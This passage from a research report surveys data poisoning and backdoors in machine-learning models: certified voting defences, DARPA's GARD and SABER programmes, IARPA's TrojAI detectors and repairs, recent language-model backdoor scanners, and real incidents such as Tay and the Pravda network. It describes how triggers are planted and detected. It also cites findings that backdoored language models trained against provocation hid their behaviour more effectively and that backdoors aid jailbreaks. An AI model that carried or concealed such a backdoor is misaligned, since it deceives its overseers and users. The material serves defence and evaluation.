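The classes are numbered, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ adds one vote to a rival class's count if that class would win a tie, and the outer brackets round down. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it is the same as removing one example and inserting another, possibly in a different part. The guarantee for the road sign therefore covers 32 altered examples.

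The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this guarantee. If the vote on his possibly poisoned data is 180 to 50, training on any clean dataset within 64 insertions or removals of it would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because clean models make mistakes too. Levine and Feizi's guarantee applies to each input separately, so it can cover a single targeted decision, whereas TRIM, the defence for regression models, guarantees only a low average error on most of the clean data.

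*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data.

### What the guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, with 60,000 training images), small photographs (CIFAR-10, with 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, with about 39,000). An image counts towards *certified accuracy* if the vote is correct and no attack of the stated size can change it. The last column gives the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%:

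| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or removals at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

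The 509 examples in the digit results are 0.85% of the training data, which is impressive, but digits are an easy task that a model can partly learn from 20 examples. On CIFAR-10, the best setting protects half of the images against nine insertions, or 0.018% of the data. Its accuracy is only 70% even without an attack, while ordinary networks of the time scored well over 90%. With 1,000 models, fewer than half of the answers are correct, so certified accuracy can't reach 50% for an attack of any size.

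The guarantee is at most $k/2$, reached when all $k$ models agree, so using more models raises the maximum. But each model then trains on less data and makes more mistakes, which splits the vote. On both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, this second effect was larger, so using more models weakened the guarantee.

Training time was a smaller problem, because each example trains only one model and the total doesn't have to grow with the number of models. By Levine and Feizi's timings, the 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor and the 3,000 digit models about 13.5 hours, and a developer could train them in parallel. Every prediction, however, requires running all the models.

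The shortage of data is much worse for large language models. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens. To guarantee that 250 inserted documents could not change an answer, a developer would need about 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the data among them would leave each with 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million weights at the study's ratio of 20 tokens per weight. Running these 500 models would take about as much computing as running the original, but they would be far less capable. If the developer kept each at the original 13 billion weights, every answer would take 500 times as much computing, and each model would still have too little data.

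Levine and Feizi found a way around the shortage when attackers can change only labels. Each model first learns from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the vote of 1,000 such models was correct on 89.0% of images, and the 50% point rose to 392 changed labels. But the developer has to trust every image, so the guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

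Later work improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models and gets stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is right, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of that limit when they use the learning algorithm that needs the least data. Much stronger guarantees would then require models that learn from fewer examples.

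### What reached the Pentagon

At an event in March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". Some of its tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US Defense Department. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

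Turek's examples were noise added to sensor data and a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. Both are evasion attacks. He didn't say whether the office had received any defences against poisoning, or whether anyone had installed the tools in a working military system.

The programme's managers had also lowered their ambitions. At the 2019 launch, DARPA quoted Siegelmann as saying, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." Draper later told the Open Source Initiative that he didn't expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He hoped instead that developers would all use ART, so that a new defence could spread quickly after each new attack. He wanted developers to have these tools before large-scale attacks began.

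GARD came closest to meeting its aims in evaluating defences. Armory, which anyone can use, gave researchers a common way to test defences against poisoning. Its developer, Two Six Technologies, later told users outside GARD to switch to a more flexible version called armory-library, according to the copy of the project's notes in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. The aim of broad defences was harder to meet. Deep Partition Aggregation is as general as DARPA wanted, since it covers any method of data poisoning up to a stated size, but few developers would accept its 70% accuracy on a task where ordinary networks exceed 90%.

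### SABER

DARPA's next programme in this area, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), will assemble a *red team*, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The team will test ground vehicles and drones that the US military could deploy within one to three years.

SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, described the plan to potential contractors in March 2025. His slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), show a picture of ART's documentation beside the statement that military red teams lack adequate tools for work in the field. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier thinking had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack sensors, data links or the surroundings.

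SABER covers more ways of poisoning than GARD did. Bastian's diagram of possible attacks includes changing the environment so that sensors record poisoned training data, breaking into a database to alter the data, and changing the model directly. The red team can combine these with electronic warfare and ordinary hacking, as long as the aim is to make the AI fail.

The schedule has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises on a ground vehicle, nine on a drone, and two to finish. The vehicles come from RACER, another DARPA programme, and carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several sensors at once. It also plans to vary how much the team knows about each system.

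The programme scores the red team with

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and money needed to produce the attack, each on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise. Suppose the three weights are equal, and the first attack slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, with $T$ and $C$ both at 1. If the team later achieves the same slowdown with 40% less time and money, its score rises by exactly 40%, though the attack does no more damage.

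This formula discourages low and slow poisoning, because an attack that takes months to prepare scores worse than an equally damaging one that takes a day. The exercises also use systems that are already built, and poisoned data has no effect until somebody retrains the model on it. The red team may therefore prefer patches and sensor interference, even though the plan allows poisoning.

DARPA still describes the risks of data poisoning as "theoretical" on its *SABER* programme page, which notes that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the conditions.

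In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems. More contracts might follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the two-year schedule started with that award, the drone exercises would begin around March 2027.

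## What did IARPA's TrojAI programme learn about finding altered models?

TrojAI showed that software can often tell a backdoored model from a clean one without seeing the training data. In most rounds of testing, the best detectors scored above 0.9 ROC-AUC. They did worse on varied sets of models. The programme's evidence on large language models comes from very few examples. TrojAI also tried to remove backdoors, but found no method that could guarantee a clean model.

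### Why inspect the finished model?

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) states the aim as detecting attacks "in a completed AI system", so that engineers can catch them before deployment. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data, so they cannot filter it. The programme mostly left data cleaning to others. It also excluded backdoors in a model's architecture, because a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

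Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, describe TrojAI as a collaboration between IARPA, NIST and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Its test teams built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors:

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models, each for one task | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
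| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models take up a quarter of the storage but are only 1% of the models. The biggest had nine billion weights.

In the early image rounds, the trigger was a coloured polygon. Later triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour, and some were photo filters that changed the whole picture. The test team also added polygons that were supposed to have no effect, so that a model couldn't learn to give a wrong answer for every picture with a polygon.

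In one of the reinforcement-learning datasets, agents learned by trial and reward to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The test team taught the poisoned agents to walk into the lava when a trigger was present by changing the reward in those cases. In a later version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could also occur by chance. An attacker could use such a trigger by arranging the scene, without tampering with the agent's sensors.

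For most rounds, NIST published some of the models with labels and kept the rest secret. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran offline on the secret models. This kept the test automatic, because researchers could not examine the secret models by hand.

At first, NIST scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time lowering their detectors' confidence, so NIST switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

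### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. A typical detector works in three steps:

1. It summarises each layer by numbers such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.
2. It trains an ordinary classifier on these summaries, using models that NIST has labelled clean or poisoned.
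3. It summarises the suspect model in the same way, and the classifier estimates the probability of a backdoor.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes one anomaly that such a detector can find. The last layer of an image classifier multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a row of weights for each class. In most networks, those outputs can't be negative. If a trigger makes the network assign every kind of picture to one class, that class has to score highly for a much wider range of outputs than usual, which tends to make the weights in its row larger.

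A defender can therefore add up each row and check for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test:

$$Q=\frac{\text{largest sum}-\text{second-largest sum}}{\text{largest sum}-\text{smallest sum}}.$$

For row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 3.5, $Q$ is the gap between the two largest sums divided by the full range, or $2.0/2.5=0.8$. The usual cutoff for five values is about 0.71, so the last class looks suspicious. Normal variation depends on the architecture, so the defender can set a better cutoff using models known to be clean or poisoned. The argument is weaker for a trigger that affects only one kind of picture.

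Another TrojAI team fed individual weights into a classifier of the same form as the bank's simple fraud filter. They subtracted the weights of a reference model, chose up to 25 informative blocks of weights, and kept the 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from poisoned ones. The classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in an image round.

Comparing individual weights between models is difficult because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves their weights but doesn't change the model's behaviour. Models trained from scratch order their neurons differently, but models fine-tuned from the same original mostly keep its order.

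The team's solution was to sort the weights in each block by size. On networks trained from scratch for another competition, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. But on one group of TrojAI image models, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards each weight's original position.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that forces a particular answer. Neural Cleanse, an influential defence for image classifiers from 2019, takes each class $t$ in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture in that class:

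$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\bigl(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

$f$ is the model, $x$ runs over clean pictures, and $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch. The mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The first term is small when the model outputs $t$, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the picture. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The defender solves this by gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the patch and keeps the model's weights fixed.

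In a clean model, turning every picture into a "speed limit" takes a large patch. If a small sticker already does this because of a backdoor, the search should find something of similar size. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes $L_t=\lVert m_t\rVert_1$ of all the classes:

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|L_t-\operatorname{median}(L)|}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}(L)}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread that ANTIDOTE also used. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If seven classes have mask sizes of 18, 85, 92, 100, 104, 110 and 121, the median is 100 and the MAD is 10. The class with the smallest mask then has an index of $82/14.8$, or 5.5, and the class with the next smallest has an index of 1.0.

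Trying every class takes a long time. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University, works on one class at a time and mostly chooses classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It occasionally picks others because the true target can look unpromising at first. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse.

Text needs a different search because words, unlike pixel values, can't be adjusted in small steps. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those by gradient descent. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words that end up with high probabilities, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. On 3,839 models, its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

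For large language models, the same group's BAIT method searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor trains a model to say "The minister has resigned over the scandal", the model also learns to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable across all of them. On 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, while five older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

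### Scores by round

In four image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93. In five language rounds up to January 2022, they were between 0.92 and 0.95. The final report gives results for both methods in seven later rounds. These are the best scores it lists under each method, with the LLM round added:

| Round | Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
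|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 432 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 720 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava grid, July 2023 | 714 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lava grid with random layout, August 2023 | 814 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 360 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
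| Large language models, April 2024 | 24 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The scores are less clear-cut, because each method won one vision round by a wide margin and they were close in most of the others.

The last column also includes detectors that don't search for a trigger. The lava-grid detector measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input, because a poisoned agent may not react against lava ahead the way a clean one does. In the language-model round, one of the two detectors with a perfect score looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually well.

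### Why the scores fall

Weight analysis detected backdoors less accurately when the researchers used larger models with the same dataset and trigger. In a larger model, a backdoor can spread over more weights, so each one changes less. For example, if every input to a neuron is 1, raising its total by 10 takes a change of 0.1 in each of 100 weights, but only 0.001 in each of 10,000. Changes that small are hard to tell from normal variation, particularly if the model has far more capacity than its task needs. Reese and colleagues warn that size isn't the only factor. Larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, which requires more training examples, and architectures differ in how clearly they show a backdoor.

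Trigger inversion slows down as the number of possible attacks grows. A model with 100 classes has 100 possible target classes, but 9,900 possible pairs of source and target classes if the trigger affects only one source class. With object detectors, the scanner must also consider which object is attacked. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one of these models, when the time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

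The search also relies on the trigger being small and consistent. A photo filter used as a trigger isn't small, because it changes every pixel. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker can also train a backdoor so that gradients provide much less information for finding the trigger.

The number of possible triggers in text is enormous. Google's BERT model has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about $7\times10^{44}$ ten-token triggers. A trigger could also be an idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed words to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

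The April 2024 round produced perfect scores, but it used an easy kind of backdoor. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and the models had memorised them so thoroughly that they often produced the whole phrase when given its first word. Given "mercury", one would continue with "laboratory thermometer". The test team then built harder backdoors, in which the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit new questions, so a search like BAIT's would have no single sentence to find.

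Detectors can also overfit, relying on peculiarities of NIST's models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and keep any change that raised their score, which gradually fits a detector to the secret test set. NIST held back a third set of models in most rounds to check for this. It also published fewer labelled examples over time, with just one clean model and one poisoned model in some rounds.

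The classifier based on individual weights did much worse when the models were more varied. It scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round, which used two architectures and one dataset, but 0.52 in the second, which used more of both. Other detectors did better under new conditions. The lava-grid detector scored 0.98 on the random layouts without adjustment, and BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the language-model round. But moving a method from images to language took substantial extra work.

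### Flaws that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this by adding grass to other pictures. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans".

Natural flaws in clean models caused false alarms throughout the programme. Trigger inversion can find a small patch that reliably changes a clean model's answer, which looks much like a planted trigger. The test team tried to reduce the problem by training models to be accurate and to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, but it persisted. In object detection, patches that exploit natural flaws could succeed more than 50% of the time. Trigger inversion often recovered real triggers so imperfectly that they worked only 50 to 70% of the time, so success rate alone couldn't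 distinguish planted triggers from natural flaws.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, compares the patch with ordinary differences between the classes. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray identifies the neurons that distinguish clean examples of the two signs, then the neurons that the patch changes. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch probably imitates part of a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the patch works through other neurons, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41% and another's by 25%.

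Such an alarm is false if the owner wants to know whether someone sabotaged the model. But the flaw is real, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it without poisoning anything.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker who can keep trying, like the gang sending payments to a fraud filter, may accept a backdoor that often fails. A weaker backdoor might also leave fewer signs in the model, so a low success rate could be another way to keep an attack low and slow.

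Reese and colleagues tested detectors on such backdoors in two rounds. In the question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors still worked almost as well. In the language-model round, detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 fell to nearly 0.5 in the worst case, about the same as guessing.

The second result comes from a very small sample. The original round had only 24 models, 12 for training detectors and 12 for testing. With six poisoned and six clean models, there are 36 pairs to rank, and one poisoned model that scores below all the clean ones lowers the ROC-AUC by 0.17. A few models could therefore account for most of a large drop. The result justifies repeating the test with more models, but the sample is too small to estimate how often detectors would fail.

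Language-model detectors may be vulnerable to weak backdoors because methods such as BAIT depend on the model having learned the attacker's response very thoroughly, and a model may not have learned it that well if the backdoor works only occasionally. Reese and colleagues cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks on language models, which found that even backdoors with low success rates can greatly increase the success of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

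### Trying to remove a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because a detector flagged it is wasteful, especially if the detector might be wrong. In its last year, TrojAI therefore ran rounds on removal, scored by *fidelity*:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}.$$

$S$ is the attack success rate. $U$ measures the model's usefulness, which for image classifiers is accuracy on clean pictures. If a repair cuts the success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is $0.90\times0.95$, or about 0.86. A repair that removes the backdoor still scores badly if it makes the model much less useful.

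In the image round, a simple method that deleted some of the weights scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method from the research institute SRI did much better. It compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures and scored 0.79, while another corrects the activity and scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). But the method has to run alongside the model, because it leaves the backdoor in the weights.

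If trigger inversion finds the trigger, the owner can retrain the model to answer correctly when the trigger appears. In one set of experiments on language tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Retraining without the real trigger can make the problem worse. When Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, some became better at recognising their triggers and hid the behaviour more effectively.

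Large language models were harder to repair. NIST measured their usefulness with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a leaderboard snapshot from the end of 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and an entry with the same name as NIST's template code scored 0.45. If a repair kept all of a model's abilities, a fidelity of 0.52 would mean cutting an attack's success rate from 90% to 43%. An attacker would still have an 81% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

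Repairing a clean model can also make it slightly worse. But Reese and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by Goldwasser and colleagues' finding that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They still call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because an owner can't be certain that nothing remains after a repair.

### Scanning language models since TrojAI

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce possible poisoned examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had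 between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

These are strong results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers. In a harder test with backdoors that made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger from most of the six models.

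*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. A single statistic, calculated from the weights of two small language models, identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The method needs no collection of known poisoned models, which removes one of the main limitations of TrojAI's weight analysis. But an attacker who knows about the statistic can train the backdoor to avoid it, and in Khilar's tests this reduced neither the backdoor's success rate nor the model's ordinary accuracy.

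A defender can also monitor a model while it runs. A *linear probe* calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when experimental backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger. According to the paper, the same signal may be missing in other kinds of model, or in a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

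In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues found a reason why backdoors in language models may be hard to isolate. They studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output to another language. Of the ten attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Unlike BadNets, which had separate neurons for its stickers, these models partly reuse components they need, so deleting those components could damage ordinary behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues are more hopeful about detection, because the overlap suggests where to look.

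*ToxScreen* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a situation much like TrojAI's, in which the defender has the model's weights but not its training data. It compares four ways of getting a model to reveal a backdoor.

### Removal methods in 2026

*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model that proposes triggers and learns from the suspect model's responses, then retrains the suspect model to ignore those triggers. This lowered attack success by an average of 76.2%. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add a backdoor of their own to the model. They found that known and unknown backdoors tend to cluster in the same part of the model's internal representation. Further training that removes the known backdoor can therefore also weaken the unknown one.

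The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) tested backdoor removal in a public competition with six tasks in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. Each task came with three backdoored models, according to the competition's *Starter Kit*. Under the rules in its *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, teams had no training data, no information about the triggers and no clean model for comparison. In the final phase, they had 24 hours on a single graphics processor to complete the evaluation.

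The final score is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation:

| Entry | Overall | Text generation, two tasks | Classification, two tasks | Multilingual, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 91.0 | 90.9 and 92.4 | 95.5 and 95.8 | 95.1 and 76.2 |
| Model trained on clean data | 87.5 | 87.3 and 89.4 | 88.2 and 91.9 | 96.8 and 71.1 |
| Weighted average of the backdoored models | 81.2 | 91.2 and 92.9 | 75.7 and 75.2 | 89.5 and 62.4 |

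The last row is the organisers' baseline, which averages the weights of the backdoored models. If a trigger works in only one of three models, averaging dilutes its effect. The baseline was slightly better than the winning method on the text-generation tasks but about 20 points behind it on classification.

The winner also scored higher than the model trained on clean data, but it may not have removed every backdoor. A score of 91 could come from 91 on both measures, or from a perfect usefulness score and a mitigation score of only 83. The competition also judged the answers that teams submitted, so a high score shows that a method suppressed the backdoors on the test inputs but doesn't establish that the model itself was clean.

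## What poisoning has been seen outside the laboratory?

The clearest public cases of poisoning are crude. Spammers have fed false labels to Gmail's spam filter, and an intern at ByteDance reportedly sabotaged the training of a model. In many other incidents that people call poisoning, someone planted text for a chatbot to look up or hid malicious code in a model file, without changing the model's weights. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". A much larger claim, about an organised poisoning trade in China, appeared that April, but it comes from a machine-written summary of a news article.

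### The cases side by side

The main thing to establish in each case is whether a trained model changed:

| Case | What somebody altered | Did a trained model change? | Evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | Users' spam labels | Probably | Account in TrojAI's final report | Some spam got through, amount unknown |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Training code | Reportedly | Press reports | Disrupted training, extent unclear |
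| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Live conversations | Unclear | Its public posts | Offensive posts, and the end of the service |
| Artists and protesters who poison web data | Public images and text | Not shown | Press reports of the tools and plans | None shown |
| Alleged poisoning trade in China, 2026 | Data for language models | Claimed | Machine-written summary | Misinformation, claimed |
| Pravda network of pro-Russian sites | Web pages | Not shown | Chatbots cite the pages | Propaganda among chatbots' sources |
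| Malware on Hugging Face | Code inside model files | No sign of it | Recovered samples | Attackers could take over users' computers |

Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of poisoning incidents outside the laboratory. *Data poisoning*, a page from the security company Vectra AI, found no incidence figure in any of the analyst reports and surveys it checked. It calls the threat "no longer theoretical", but its first two examples are malware in a Hugging Face repository, which wasn't poisoning, and the *Nature Medicine* experiment on false medical articles, which took place in a laboratory.

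### False labels, sabotaged code and a chatbot

Gmail's filter learns partly from its users, who can mark a message as spam or as legitimate. Spammers exploited this by mass-reporting spam as legitimate from accounts they controlled. Suppose 1,000 real users mark a message as spam and 4,000 fake accounts mark it as legitimate. Only 20% of the labels are "spam", so a filter that weights every account equally will learn to let similar messages through. If it gave each fake account a twentieth of the weight of a real one, for instance because the account was new, "spam" would make up 83% of the weighted labels.

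This is data poisoning by relabelling, not a clean-label attack, since anyone who read the messages would reject the labels. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who adapted their methods and gradually got past the filter, so this is also a real-world example of poisoning in small steps over many training rounds. They don't say how much the filter changed or how much spam it let through.

According to a Chinese news report that Reuters cited, the ByteDance intern sabotaged training by manipulating code and making other unauthorised changes. This didn't require planting any training examples. If the changes affected the finished weights, it was model poisoning. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that information is limited, and it isn't clear whether ByteDance ever used a damaged model. They also list insiders who had the kind of access that poisoning requires, but who were accused of stealing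 AI code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo.

The chatbot Tay is the oldest of these cases and the hardest to classify. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. Coordinated users soon got it to post racist and explicit messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Lakera, a security company, says the shutdown came within 16 hours and calls the case "a clear instance of data poisoning". Outpost24's *What is AI Data Poisoning?* is more careful, noting that nobody inserted malicious samples into a fixed training dataset.

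Whether Tay was poisoned depends on whether it trained on the abuse it received. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without any change to its weights, because a user asked it to or because the sentence is still in the conversation. If it trains on its conversations, it might also produce that sentence the next day for somebody else. The offensive posts would look identical in both cases, so they can't show whether Tay had trained on the abuse.

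### Poisoning as protest

Some artists openly poison data by using a tool called Nightshade to alter their own pictures slightly before posting them. The changes are almost invisible to people but make it harder for AI systems to learn from the pictures. This is a clean-label attack if the caption still describes what a person sees.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose supporters want future chatbots to learn so much false material that people stop trusting them. Some propose flooding the web with misleading AI-generated text, and others discuss uploading deliberately corrupted information.

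This would be an availability attack, and the 250-document study is weaker evidence that it would work than its supporters might think. The poison in that study contained a trigger that the clean text lacked, whereas a false statement about a famous event has to compete with every page that describes the event correctly. If there are 20,000 such pages, 250 false ones make up about 1.2% of the total. For an obscure subject with only ten correct pages, 250 false ones would make up 96%, so protesters could do more damage there, though fewer people would notice.

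TechRadar documents the protesters' tools and intention but gives no example of a commercial model that got worse. It also warns of collateral damage, because protesters can't control who trains on the material they post. A large developer with good filters might discard a page that a small one keeps. In the other search for tampering with web data, Carlini and colleagues checked expired domains in image datasets and also found nothing malicious.

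The Chinese allegation is more serious. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a "covert industry chain" that injects false data and backdoors into large models, and says this has already caused misinformation and other harms. The summary is machine-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

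If the allegation is true, the poisoning would be far larger than any other case in the table. But pages that chatbots look up could also cause false answers and disrupted markets, without any change to a model. To establish that a backdoor exists, investigators would need to name a model and show that a trigger changes its behaviour.

### Text that a chatbot looks up

The Pravda network consists of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication for US government contractors, cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing the network's domains.

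Those citations are good evidence that the propaganda reaches chatbots, but weak evidence of poisoning. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. A chatbot can therefore cite a page published months after its training ended. Adding a page to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and neither does prompt injection.

Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with web search on and off. If a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30 of 100 answers with search and in 2 of 100 without it, most of the problem comes from the pages it looks up. If it repeats the claim in 28 of 100 answers without search, the claim is probably in the model's weights.

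Even that wouldn't prove that the Pravda sites put it there, because other sites may have copied the claim. Researchers could look for an invented detail that appeared only on the network's pages. They could also test a version of the model trained before the network published the claim. If that version gives the same false answer, the claim must have reached it some other way.

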